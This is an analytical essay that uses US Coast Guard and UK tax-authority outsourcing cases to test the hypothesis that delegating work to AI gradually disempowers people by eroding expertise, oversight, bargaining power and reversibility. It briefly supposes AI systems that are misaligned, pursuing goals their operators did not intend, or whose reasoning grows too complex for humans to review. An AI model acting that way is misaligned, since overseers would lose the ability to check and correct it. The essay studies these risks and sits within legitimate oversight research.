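# What governments' loss of capacity through outsourcing predicts about human disempowerment by AI delegation

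## How contracting out can weaken a government, and the claim about AI

Contracting out, or outsourcing, means paying an outside organisation, such as a company or charity, to do work that a government's own staff did or could do. The work ranges from cleaning offices to designing ships and supervising people on probation. The United States government was already paying private firms to collect taxes and deliver mail in its early years, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Presidential Transition Memorandum No. 6* (2001). The OECD's *Production costs and outsourcing* reports that governments in its mostly rich member countries spent on average 9.2 percent of GDP on outsourcing in 2023. About two thirds of that went on goods and services for the governments' own use, and the rest on services, such as health care, that contractors supply to the public. The figure includes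 ordinary purchases of things no government would produce itself, so it overstates contracting out as defined here. Moynihan's *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity* puts US federal procurement at about $750 billion, roughly twice what the government spends on its own employees.

A government that stops doing a job may eventually forget how to do it. It may then be unable to judge the contractor's work, credibly threaten to leave the contractor, or take the work back. Some AI researchers fear a similar loss of capacity on a larger scale, with people gradually handing work and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer understand or undo what those systems do. Governments have decades of experience with contractors but only a few years with AI of this kind, so outsourcing is one of the few sources of evidence on whether such losses happen, how far they go, and whether anyone recovers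 from them.

### Why governments buy work, and what remains for their staff

Governments usually contract out work to cut costs. In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Donald Kettl (2016) said that most observers want the government to contract out when doing so is cheaper, but that they have no agreed method for finding out when it is. He cited a survey that found government employees cheaper in 33 of 35 occupations, though he had no doubt that contracting saves money in other cases. A closely related reason is the hope that competition will keep suppliers motivated. Contractors also bring skills that an agency lacks or needs only for a while.

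Staffing caps are a less obvious reason. The National Academy of Public Administration described how Congress and successive presidents limited the number of federal employees or the money for their salaries, and agencies responded by hiring contractors who worked as staff in all but name. These contractors planned programmes, drew up budgets, wrote rules and even supervised other contractors. Congressional hearings on whether agencies relied too much on contractors revealed that a contractor had written the Secretary's testimony. Caps affect how the evidence should be read, because an agency that contracts out under a cap is already short of people, and its weakness may be as much a cause of the contract as a result of it.

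A government that contracts out work is still responsible for the outcome. Someone on its side has to specify what it wants, choose a supplier and check the result, which are the three tasks of what Kettl calls a smart buyer. Someone must also pay in a way that rewards what the government wants, and replace a supplier that fails. Kettl found poor contract management in half of the 32 areas on the list of federal activities that Congress's auditors consider most prone to waste and mismanagement. But agencies can evidently learn to buy well, since 24 areas had come off the list over 25 years, and better contract management was essential in half of those.

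Official rules specify what staff must be able to do. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) forbids contracts for "inherently governmental functions", meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that only officials may do it. For other work that is critical to an agency's mission, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) lets contractors take part if enough federal employees can understand what the agency needs, come up with alternatives, oversee the contractor and keep operations going if the contractor defaults. Under the same guidance, reliance on contractors is not a concern in itself. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) similarly expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer", able to see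 where work is needed, specify it, supervise it and decide whether to accept it.

### Hollow states, principals and agents

Scholars of public administration use the term "hollow state" for a government that keeps formal responsibility for services while others carry them out. *Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses the phrase as a metaphor for the growing use of third parties, often nonprofit organisations, to deliver social services and act in the state's name. Much of its evidence comes from mental health care in American cities, where a government might award a single contract for a whole system and have almost no further part in it.

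Milward and Provan's findings were milder than the term "hollow state" suggests. In Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015), Milward said that such systems perform reasonably well when the arrangements are fairly stable, control is fairly centralised between the government and a lead contractor, and there is enough money for the number of clients. He worried that contracting can grow faster than a government's ability to control it. A hollow state may therefore work or go wrong, and Milward and Provan left open how it affects the state's legitimacy in citizens' eyes.

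Economists and political scientists usually analyse the risks of contracting out as a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the government, wants something done. The agent, here the contractor, does it, knows more about the work, and has interests that only partly match the principal's. The contractor can use its greater knowledge to sell the government more than it needs, overcharge or deliver shoddy work. Moynihan finds this logic useful but objects to its assumption that the government always holds power over the contractor and can replace it with another. In the simple version of the model, the gap in knowledge is a given. But if staff forget how to do the work once they stop doing it, the gap widens with every year of the contract, and a bargain that was fair at signing can become lopsided even if the contractor acts in good faith.

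### Four abilities and a suspected chain

In-house capacity is the skilled staff, knowledge and systems that an organisation has of its own. Four abilities depend on it:

- expertise, which is knowing how to do the work
- oversight, which is judging whether the supplier does it well
- bargaining power, which is being able to refuse or replace the supplier
- reversal, which is being able to undo a decision or take the work back

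In the suspected chain, staff stop doing the work, and their skills fade or they leave. The agency then comes to rely on the supplier's own reports to check the work, has less leverage over the supplier, and finds it costly to take the work back. A contract that went badly is weak evidence for any of these steps, because agencies can buy badly for many reasons and may have been incompetent before they signed. It helps to say in advance what would count against each step.

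The chain starts only if government staff stop doing the work. An agency may hire contractors for extra work while its own employees keep doing their existing work, or it may split the work between the two. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells agencies to keep enough work for federal employees to build skills and retain knowledge of how operations run. If contract spending rises but as many employees as before still do the same kind of work, the agency's capacity has not begun to erode.

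Whether skill then fades is the hardest step to judge. The worry is deskilling, the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because someone or something else does the work. Experienced people retire or go to work for the supplier, and recruits never learn. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington make this charge against governments' use of consultants in *The Big Con*. *Remaking Federal Procurement* counters that managing contracts takes different skills from producing computers, schools or job training oneself, and the National Academy of Public Administration took much the same view. According to *Remaking Federal Procurement*, in the early 2000s the US Department of Energy spent 94 percent of its budget on contracted goods and services, and the space agency NASA spent 78 percent. NASA's record suggests that heavy contracting is not enough to destroy competence, since in 2016 Kettl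 named it among the agencies that had improved by managing contractors better.

That does not settle the matter, because NASA may have kept enough engineers doing engineering to recognise good work. The British nuclear regulator wants core safety knowledge inside the operator's organisation, but allows some of the people who hold it to be contractors, provided that they train and work under the operator's own arrangements. On this view, who employs the experts matters less than whether the organisation holds the knowledge. An agency that still writes its own specifications and cost estimates years after handing over the work, and gets them about right, would be evidence against fading skill.

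Oversight fails when the buyer relies on the seller for information about the work. The US Office of Personnel Management paid a company, U.S. Investigative Services, to run background checks on government employees, and tied part of the fee to the number of security clearances the company approved. Investigators later found that the company had long been certifying unfinished checks as complete. As Kettl told the subcommittee, it had cleared both Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents, and the man who shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. The case shows the danger of taking a supplier's word, but it does not show that the office had lost a skill. Either the payment formula or budget cuts alone could have caused the failure. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, reforms in the 1990s drastically cut the number of middle managers who oversaw contractors.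 This step of the chain would look doubtful if agencies with little hands-on skill regularly caught faults through their own tests before the supplier admitted them, or if auditors elsewhere in government did so for them.

A government may have little leverage over its suppliers because it never had much, not because outsourcing eroded its skills. Kettl found in *Sharing Power* that governments rarely buy in truly competitive markets. Moynihan distinguishes suppliers that a new government can easily drop from those in defence and technology, where contracts are expensive to break, systems depend on one another, and officials have learned helplessness. Of these obstacles, only the helplessness is part of the chain. Politics can also protect a supplier, whatever officials know. The US tax agency showed with Direct File that it could build a free filing service, and Moynihan gives vendors such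 as Intuit much of the blame for the country's lack of a lasting one. An agency with faded skills that still changed supplier when a contract ended, at no more than ordinary cost, would be evidence against this step. Evidence for the step would be stronger where several suppliers wanted the work and the agency could not judge between them.

The chain ends in lock-in, where changing supplier or system costs so much that the buyer stays with one it would rather leave. To escape, the buyer has to insource, or bring the work back to its own staff, which means hiring people whom the supplier may employ and recovering records that the supplier may hold. If agencies with little remaining skill can do this within a normal budget and a year or two, the last step of the chain is wrong. A slow and expensive recovery would be consistent with the chain but not with a stronger version in which recovery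 is impossible, and that difference matters for the claim about AI.

### The claim about AI

AI delegation means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people handled before. Often it is also contracting out. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, and that the government built it with Microsoft on OpenAI's models. A common safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an automated system's actions before they take effect. That person is in much the same position as an official who signs off a contractor's work, and needs the same expertise to judge the work before approving it.

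Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society by delegating to AI in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought to run. As AI takes over this labour and thought, the paper argues, institutions could drift away from what people want. Competition would add pressure to replace people, since a state that keeps humans in its administration or army may fall behind one that does not.

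Kulveit and colleagues make two closely related arguments about states, one of which concerns capacity. Politicians would still nominally make the decisions, but they would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning might be too complex for people to review, and the review might itself need more AI. Oversight boards would still exist but would struggle to control anything. In discussing the economy, they add that people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so deskilling could start before the delegation does.

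The other argument starts from states' need for their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate them, grant them rights and listen to them. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their people. An automated police force or army would also have no human members who could refuse an order.

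Outsourcing can be evidence only for or against the capacity argument. A ministry that hands its computers to a contractor still depends on its citizens' taxes, and the contractor's employees vote and can refuse to comply. The history of contracting therefore doesn't show what a state does once it has no use for its population, and oil states are better evidence on that question. A reader can also accept one argument without the other. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states might neglect citizens whose labour has lost its value, but predicts that power will concentrate in a few owners, executives and officials. It argues that there is little reason to think those few would also lose control, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their operators did not intend.

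Kulveit and colleagues' capacity argument is a projection about AI-run government, and it names no agency where the loss has happened. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, in nearly the same steps as the chain for contractors: delegation erodes human capacity, the loss of capacity makes it impossible to contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. Other writers doubt that one step leads so surely to the next. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that citizens already delegate lawmaking to representatives and remain free as long as they can understand, criticise and replace them. For AI it asks only that some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can object and institutions can make changes. This is close to the idea of an intelligent customer,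 applied to a whole society.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a test for permanence: people must have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence alone meets neither condition. If a government loses a skill and later rebuilds it at great expense, that supports the worry that delegation erodes control, but it counts against the claim that the erosion cannot be undone, at least where the supplier is a contractor. Contractors employ people who still have the skill, but when the work is delegated to AI systems, there may be no such people. This is one of several reasons to be careful with the comparison.

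## The US Coast Guard's Deepwater ship programme

In the late 1990s the US Coast Guard began a programme called Deepwater to replace or modernise the over 90 cutters (its larger vessels) and 200 aircraft it used more than about 50 miles from shore. It was the largest purchase in the service's history. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to run the programme, at an expected cost of $17 billion over 30 years.

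The joint venture was a lead systems integrator, a contractor that designs, buys and manages a whole programme. A traditional prime contractor builds what the government has ordered, whereas a lead systems integrator also works out what the government should order. Supporters, as Grasso (2010) recounts in *Defense Acquisition*, argue that very complex programmes need this arrangement and that it can encourage innovation and better technical oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepted that working so closely with a contractor can make it easier to adapt when priorities shift, but thought the arrangement would weaken the government's oversight in the long run. The GAO had called Deepwater "risky" in 2001, a year before the Coast Guard signed the contract.

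The Coast Guard wanted an integrator partly because it lacked staff with the experience to manage so many purchases at once. Since this shortage came before the contract, Deepwater is poor evidence that contracting out makes skills fade. It is better evidence about the later steps of the suspected chain, because the Coast Guard soon lost much of its ability to check the work or change supplier.

### How the contract weakened oversight

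The Coast Guard gave the joint venture broad goals, such as being able to intercept illegal immigrants. The joint venture chose the ships and aircraft to meet those goals and wrote their specifications. Coast Guard officials later told auditors that they could not reject any single component because the joint venture had priced its proposal as a package. GAO found in *Coast Guard* (2008) that the service could not trace the proposed equipment's performance back to the missions it was for.

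The Coast Guard also let the contractors choose suppliers, again because it lacked the expertise to do so itself. According to GAO's *Contract Management* (2004), Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman each decided whether to hold a competition for a piece of equipment or supply it themselves. By September 2003 the Coast Guard had committed $596 million to the joint venture. Nearly all of it went to the two companies, and over 40 percent stayed with them or their subsidiaries. This does not prove the Coast Guard overpaid, since competitions among subcontractors had set the prices for the first five years. But the Coast Guard did not measure the level of competition, and the companies did not have to notify it before giving themselves the work.

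The Coast Guard had to report cost overruns to its parent department, Homeland Security, only for Deepwater as a whole, and the threshold was so high that GAO thought only a catastrophe would trigger it. A single class of ship could go far over budget without the Coast Guard having to report it. The Coast Guard had also exempted Deepwater from its own manual for major purchases, arguing that the manual suited individual ships and aircraft better than an integrated system.

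The checks that remained were weak. Coast Guard reports from the first year recorded problems with schedules, performance and cost control, yet the service rated the joint venture at 87 percent, or "very good", and paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus. The rating left out the comments of the specialist who monitored the design and delivery of ships, and he learned this only when GAO interviewed him. To judge whether Deepwater was saving money, the Coast Guard had planned to compare its cost with that of replacing ships and aircraft the traditional way, but it instead used the joint venture's own cost proposal plus 10 percent as the benchmark.

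Some of this was the Coast Guard's own doing. The programme said it needed 264 staff in 2004, but it had money for 224 and had filled only 209 posts. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had not asked for enough money to fill the gap. Military staff also moved to other jobs every three or four years, taking what they had learned with them.

Even so, the Coast Guard had engineers who could spot design faults. During the design of the largest new vessel, the National Security Cutter, they warned that it might not last as long as intended. They recommended changes, but the contract gave them only an advisory role, and the programme ignored their recommendations. GAO thought that following them could have avoided some of the later costs. An agency can evidently lose oversight while it still has expertise.

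A government can also lose bargaining power quickly. In 2004, less than two years after signing, officials told GAO that switching to another integrator was not realistic. The joint venture had chosen Deepwater's ships and aircraft, so dropping the joint venture would have meant a new plan for the whole programme. The contract's design explains this lock-in better than fading skill does, because two years is too short for skill loss to have contributed much.

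### What went wrong with the ships and boats

An early project was to lengthen the Coast Guard's 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet. The contract called for converting all 49, but by 2004 the first conversion was late and the Coast Guard had found unexpectedly severe hull corrosion on 22 of the boats. In November 2006 the head of the Coast Guard permanently halted the conversions because of operational and safety concerns. Washington Technology's *Coast Guard acquisition in smoother waters* (2009) reports that the Coast Guard rejected completed boats because they were severely defective. The conversions cost an estimated $95 million, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009).

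The Coast Guard had put $288 million into projects that it cancelled or restructured by 2009, including $119 million for an unmanned aircraft. That was about 5 percent of what Congress had provided for Deepwater, so most of the money went to projects that survived.

Even the projects that survived did not necessarily meet a need. The Coast Guard paid for and accepted the first National Security Cutter before it had determined whether the ship's planned capabilities would meet mission needs. In 2006, with the ship already under construction, it acknowledged that it had no proper requirements document to judge the ship by, and it wrote one afterwards. By 2009 the estimated cost of the eight planned cutters had risen from $3.45 billion to $4.75 billion. The contract did not cause all of this increase. GAO attributed $434 million of it to economic factors such as the price of labour and materials,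 and $86 million to correcting structural fatigue on the first three ships. The cutters were not necessarily bad ships, either. *Coast Guard takes control from Deepwater's integrators* (Strohm, 2010) reports that the subcommittee's chairman noted at a 2010 House hearing that supporters considered them extremely capable, and that critics thought the contractors had cared more about designing a profitable ship.

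The clearest failure of specification was in a much smaller project, the Long-Range Interceptor, a boat that larger cutters carry and launch from the stern. The Coast Guard accepted the joint venture's specifications without checking them against its missions, and ordered the boat. Coast Guard staff then found that the fuel tank was too small for the promised range of 400 nautical miles and that the boat needed a more powerful electrical system. Fixing these problems and making other changes raised the price of designing and building it from $744,621 to almost $3 million.

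Officials also told GAO that no mission would require the boat's proposed top speed of 45 knots. At 22,000 pounds, the boat was too heavy for the cutter's launch system, which the Coast Guard had to pay to modify. The Coast Guard decided to stop after the first boat. The staff who found these faults could probably have found most of them on paper if someone had asked them to write the requirements first.

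### Taking the programme back

Much of the pressure for change came from outside the Coast Guard. In April 2007 the Commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that the service would take over as lead systems integrator. Nextgov's *Coast Guard boots lead integrator* reported that Congress was holding its sixth hearing of the year on Deepwater, that the Justice Department was investigating possible fraud, and that lawmakers were promoting at least five bills on lead systems integrators. Allen said the service had relied too much on contractors, and blamed tight budgets, a shortage of contracting expertise in government and a loss of focus on the government's own role.

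Valerie Bailey Grasso, who had studied lead systems integrators for the Congressional Research Service, was puzzled by the Coast Guard's decision to take back authority. Most agencies said they used integrators because they lacked expertise, and she told Nextgov, "it is not clear to me what has changed." Her doubt was reasonable, because the Coast Guard built up its expertise after taking back authority.

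In the summer of 2007 the Coast Guard moved Deepwater into a single directorate for all major purchases. Project managers, who had previously monitored the joint venture without being able to make decisions, became responsible for cost, schedule and performance. Coast Guard staff replaced company staff as leaders of the joint teams. The service also named technical authorities, which are offices with the power to set engineering standards and approve designs. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security resumed approving major decisions, which it had left to the Coast Guard since 2003.

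Outside inspectors took over some of the checking. The first National Security Cutter had to meet 987 standards for its hull, mechanical and electrical systems, and the joint venture was responsible for submitting the documents for 892 of them. From the third ship on, the Coast Guard planned to have the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent body that sets and applies ship standards, review about 200. A Navy inspection board ran the first ship's acceptance trials in April 2008.

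The Coast Guard also began holding its own competitions. It stopped the joint venture's design work on a new patrol boat, the Fast Response Cutter, after spending about $39 million. In September 2008 it awarded Bollinger Shipyards an $88.2 million contract to design and build the first boat, based on a modified commercial design.

Reported costs rose as the Coast Guard took more control of Deepwater. It began to report overruns separately for each type of ship and aircraft, and reported two in 2007 alone. By then the official estimate for the whole programme had risen to $24.2 billion, partly because the service wanted new capabilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials told GAO that this figure was the joint venture's forecast of its contract costs, not a traditional estimate. As Coast Guard staff made their own estimates, they found about $2.7 billion in extra costs, an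 increase of 39 percent for the equipment they had re-examined. Part of the apparent cost growth under government control was spending that the old figures had left out, such as $124 million for spare parts for a patrol aircraft.

Hiring was slow. In 2008 almost 20 percent of the jobs in the Coast Guard's acquisition workforce were vacant, and support contractors filled some of the gaps. Every cost analyst in the aviation programme worked for a contractor, though managers would have preferred government employees. By April 2009 the Coast Guard had filled 717 of 855 acquisition positions. In November 2010, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011), it had filled 832 of 951, reducing the vacancy rate to 13 percent. Although the Coast Guard no longer let one contractor run the programme, support contractors still made up a quarter of the acquisition workforce, and engineers remained hard to recruit.

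The Coast Guard also borrowed expertise from other agencies. By 2011 it had 81 agreements to use their contracts and staff, more than 50 of them with the Navy. Navy cost estimators and contracting staff helped it prepare to negotiate for the fourth National Security Cutter. An agency doing work that no one else in government does would not have this great advantage. Extra money also helped. For the 2010 fiscal year, Congress gave Deepwater about $100 million more than the Coast Guard had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition* (2009).

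Software was among the harder things to recover. The first version of the fleet's command and communications system contained software that belonged to Lockheed Martin, so the Coast Guard depended on the company to maintain it. In February 2009 the Coast Guard gave the joint venture another order, worth up to $77.7 million, that included some of the software's data rights, hoping to let other companies compete for later versions. The Pentagon's dependence on AI suppliers raises a similar problem.

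The date when the Coast Guard took full control depends on what counts as control. GAO considered the Coast Guard to be the lead integrator by July 2009, although the joint venture still had about $2.3 billion of work under contract that May. In March 2010 a senior official told Congress that the service had taken full control of developing the National Security Cutter. The joint venture's contract expired in January 2011, almost four years after Allen's announcement. Even then, the Coast Guard still worked with the companies behind the venture, buying further cutters directly from Northrop Grumman.

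The Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2010 barred the service from using private lead systems integrators for new contracts, with some exceptions for existing projects. Congress had already told the Defense Department, whose Future Combat Systems programme for the Army had drawn similar criticism, to stop hiring new lead systems integrators for major systems from October 2010. The Coast Guard had formally agreed in March 2009 to give the joint venture no new work after its current term, so the ban did not cause the service's recovery, but it prevented a return to private integrators when hiring staff proved difficult. A report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government concluded that a government that does its own integrating needs more acquisition staff and better contracting skills.

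### Was the programme too ambitious for anyone?

Deepwater may have been too ambitious for either the joint venture or the government to deliver. After four years of government management, the estimated cost had reached $29.3 billion, and GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) called the approved programme unachievable. It needed more money each year than Congress was likely to provide. A study of possible fleets assumed spending of up to $1.7 billion a year, more than Congress had recently given the Coast Guard for all its major purchases. Officials said they did not intend to consider a smaller fleet than planned. Government Executive's *After Deepwater* (2012) mentions an artificial end date as another reason for the programme's failure.

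The best test of this explanation is the Offshore Patrol Cutter, the most expensive part of Deepwater. The Coast Guard stopped the joint venture's design work on it in 2006 and started again under its own management, setting the requirements and choosing the shipbuilders itself. If the integrator had been the main problem, this ship should have gone much better.

The estimated cost of the Coast Guard's 25 Offshore Patrol Cutters rose from $12.5 billion in 2012 to $17.6 billion in 2022. Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) blamed a 2018 hurricane and the Coast Guard's decision to let design and construction overlap. The first ship is more than five years late. In July 2025 the Coast Guard cancelled two of the first four ships, and that November the shipbuilder announced that it had stopped work on the other two, according to HSToday. A second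 builder, Austal USA, began its first cutter in August 2024, again without a stable design. WorkBoat reported that the government responded to GAO's criticism by saying the design was 94 percent mature before Austal began its second ship a year later. Austal started a third in August 2026, according to Naval Today's *Construction starts on third US Coast Guard Heritage-class OPC* (2026).

The Coast Guard's new heavy icebreaker, the Polar Security Cutter, has had similar trouble. The Coast Guard started from a German design but modified the design heavily. The first ship's construction cost has risen from $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion, and gCaptain reports that it will not arrive before 2030. A smaller icebreaker, the Arctic Security Cutter, is on budget and on schedule, according to MarineLink's *Bollinger Shipyards Remains on Track for US Arctic Security Cutter Program* (2026). But that article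 covers an official visit to the builder's yard early in production, when there had been little time for things to go wrong.

The Navy's record suggests that more in-house expertise would not have been enough for the Coast Guard. In April 2026 GAO told Congress that both services' shipbuilding programmes had fallen short for two decades and were together billions of dollars over budget. The Navy had lent the Coast Guard many experts, yet in 2025 it announced a shift away from its own Constellation class of frigates after taking up contract options worth over $3 billion. Robbin Laird (2025), in *The Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter Program*, sees the Coast Guard's latest troubles as part of a pattern rooted in how it approaches large investments.

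Overambition and a habit of building before the design was ready probably explain much of Deepwater's delay and expense, and both outlasted the joint venture. But the contract is why the Coast Guard could not reject a component, and why it bought a boat built for a speed it would never use. The contract also limited what the Coast Guard could do when a supplier disappointed it. In 2004 it thought it could not realistically replace its integrator. In 2025 it cancelled two ships, looked for another company to finish them, and already had a second shipyard working on the same class.

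## The British tax authority's computer systems

The Coast Guard lost control of Deepwater too quickly for fading skills to explain much of the loss. Britain's tax authority offers a longer test, because outside companies have run much of its computing since 1994. That year the Inland Revenue, which collected income and company taxes, gave the American firm EDS a ten-year contract. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in *ASPIRE* (2006) that the department valued the contract at £1 billion when it signed but eventually paid £2.5 billion, mostly because it kept asking for more work. Accenture ran a separate system for National Insurance, the contributions that entitle people to a state pension and other benefits.

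The French firm Capgemini took over from EDS in 2004 under a contract called Aspire. A year later the Inland Revenue merged with the customs service to form HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and Aspire soon covered most of the new department's computing.

### Paying companies to compete

A government considering outsourcing can compare the bids with the cost of its own staff. By the time the EDS contract neared its end, the Inland Revenue had no such figure, because its own staff no longer did the work. Instead, it built an estimate from industry research on prices, profit margins and productivity, which was at best a rough guide. The revised estimate was £3.6 billion. Both final bids were more than a fifth lower, because the bidders counted on larger efficiency gains than the department had assumed.

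The department began planning in 1998, six years before its contract with EDS ended, but other companies showed little interest at first because they saw little chance of beating EDS. The department's lawyers warned that EDS's competitors could challenge an extension in court, so officials urged senior managers in the industry to bid. They also promised to pay the costs that only a new supplier would face, and left those costs out when they compared bids, because they feared that otherwise only EDS could win.

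The department spent £27.5 million on the procurement and £47.5 million on the handover, or £75 million in all. Some of that paid for its own staff, lawyers and advisers, as in any large purchase. Securing competition added about £52 million, made up of £8.6 million towards bidders' costs and £43.3 million in handover payments to suppliers. Capgemini received £37.6 million for taking over, while EDS estimated it would have needed £4.4 million. Capgemini's handover payment included a 15.5 percent profit margin, and the department negotiated it only after awarding the contract, when it no longer had a rival bidder.

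The premium was probably worth paying. The whole £75 million was about 2 percent of the new contract's expected value. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), changing supplier cut expected costs by £1.6 billion compared with continuing the old contract. EDS and Accenture's joint bid was £32 million cheaper than Capgemini's £2.83 billion bid, but the department thought Capgemini's was technically much better.

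The tax systems kept running during the six-month handover. Exit clauses obliged EDS to cooperate, and about 96 percent of its staff on the contract moved to Capgemini. The National Insurance system was harder to hand over. Accenture's staff were less willing to move, and the department knew little about the technology. Accenture also owned the rights to the software, so the department paid £14 million to keep using it. Capgemini's first attempt to move the system to new equipment had problems, and Capgemini kept Accenture on as a subcontractor.

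The switch from EDS to Capgemini counts against a strict version of the suspected chain, in which a buyer that no longer does the work cannot change supplier. The department paid companies to compete, which buyers do not normally do, but the cost was small. It needed the people who understood the systems to keep working on them, and it mattered much less whether EDS or Capgemini employed them.

### What Aspire delivered and what it cost

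HMRC's computing became more reliable under Aspire. In 2007–08 each full-time employee lost 2,736 working minutes, more than a week of work, because computers were unavailable. By 2013–14 the loss had fallen to 387 minutes, less than a day. Capgemini was the contractor in both years, so these figures do not show that it did better than EDS. HMRC also completed 95 percent of its major technology projects from April 2008 without a serious incident. Its operating costs fell by 30 percent between 2006–07 and 2013–14, and the auditors considered Aspire central to improvements like these.

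Aspire was also expensive. HMRC paid £7.9 billion for it between July 2004 and March 2014, after adjusting for inflation, and the major suppliers made £1.2 billion of that in profit. The contract accounted for 84 percent of HMRC's technology spending. In 2014 the National Audit Office expected the total to reach £10.4 billion by June 2017, compared with the £4.1 billion HMRC had assumed when it evaluated Capgemini's bid.

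Most of the difference was extra work. HMRC spent £3.0 billion on additional projects and services, £2.3 billion on a three-year extension and £1.0 billion on absorbing the customs service's computers. It did not test the market for any significant part of this work, even though comparisons with other companies' prices suggested that it was paying above the market rate. HMRC and Capgemini also changed the scope, schedule or budget of over 80 percent of projects after agreeing them, which made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account.

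### Selling the right to leave

The original contract let HMRC hold competitions for services, compare prices and share in unusually high profits. HMRC gave up many of these rights in later negotiations because it needed quick savings to meet its budgets. The table shows the main exchanges, as described in the National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016).

| Year | What HMRC gained | What HMRC gave up |
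|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Savings | The right to withdraw services from Aspire; three more years for Capgemini, to June 2017 |
| 2009 | Savings | Competition, by granting the suppliers exclusivity; price comparisons until 2011; part of its share of high profits; freedom to spend less than a fixed minimum |
| 2011–12 | Savings; a limited right to withdraw services and hold competitions; an outline deal to manage the main subcontractors itself | More of its share of high profits; competition for Fujitsu's services |

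HMRC gave up its rights in return for negotiated savings, which it estimated at £750 million by March 2014. A department with excellent engineers might have made the same bargains under the same budget pressure. But HMRC did lack expertise, and a committee of MPs concluded in 2015 that suppliers had outmanoeuvred it at key moments.

In 2006 HMRC was trying to cut its own staff from 30 percent to 20 percent of the people working on its technology, with suppliers providing the rest. Of the 15 officials who had worked on the Aspire procurement, only one was still in post soon after the award. The National Audit Office nevertheless judged at the time that HMRC had enough expertise to check its suppliers' proposals. In 2014 the audit office concluded that HMRC had depended too heavily on the suppliers' technical skill from 2004 to 2012, which had limited its ability to manage the contract commercially.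 It seems that even auditors can find it hard to tell how dependent a department has become on its suppliers.

### Leaving Aspire

The push to leave came from the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of the government. In 2010 it announced that long contracts with one main supplier did not give the best value or innovation, and by 2011 HMRC accepted that Aspire had to change. From 2012 HMRC took back responsibility for the overall design of its systems. In January 2012 it reached the outline deal to manage the main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture, so that it could learn what they did. The deal took effect only in January 2015, after MPs pressed HMRC about the delay.

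In November 2014 HMRC proposed to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and bring in up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff. Three months later the Department for Work and Pensions announced that it was extending its own technology contract. The Cabinet Office had approved this as an exception to its rule against extensions, but Capgemini argued that the government had changed its position. It demanded extensions for some Aspire services in return for handing over others early. Mark Dearnley, HMRC's technology chief, told the Public Accounts Committee that HMRC had not known about the other department's extension (*Managing and Replacing the Aspire Contract*, 2016). He did not think the extension had changed the outcome, because leaving Aspire completely by 2017 would have been too risky anyway.

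In July 2015, ministers approved only a first stage. That December, 228 staff and contractors moved to Revenue and Customs Digital Technology Services (RCDTS), a new government-owned company. Its pay packages suited people from private firms better than civil service terms did. About 27 percent of the staff due to transfer chose not to, a smaller share than HMRC had expected.

Under its revised plan, HMRC would bring eight of Capgemini's and Fujitsu's services in-house by June 2017, replace five through new procurements and leave five with the two companies until 2020. It set a budget of up to £700 million and expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21, roughly a quarter of what the same services had cost. About three quarters of the saving would come from paying less towards suppliers' profits and overheads.

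The plan HMRC chose had an estimated net benefit 30 to 60 percent lower than a plan to bring more services in-house, mainly because HMRC would keep paying suppliers' margins. HMRC accepted this to protect the collection of over £500 billion a year in tax. The risk of a failed handover gives an established supplier leverage even over an expert buyer, because a failure could cost more than years of high prices.

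HMRC had to rebuild its expertise at the same time. By April 2016 it had permanently filled 18 of 20 senior technology posts, eight of them from outside. It assessed about two thirds of its technology staff and found that on average they were not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required, though Dearnley put the industry average slightly higher, at 29 percent. HMRC also depended on outsiders for the exit. It expected about 100 of the programme's 240 staff to come from the private sector in 2016, and it hired the consultancy Bain to help design the new arrangements.

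HMRC delayed deciding what should follow in 2020, partly because it expected to understand its existing systems better by 2018. Richard Bacon, an MP on the committee, asked whether HMRC had also "outsourced the knowledge" about its technology. Dearnley replied that this was inevitable in any large "black-box" deal and that HMRC was learning the details as it broke up the contract. The exchange is strong evidence that contracting out can leave a department without expertise. HMRC probably never had much of the missing knowledge, since suppliers had built many of the systems, but deskilling includes failing to acquire skills as well as losing them.

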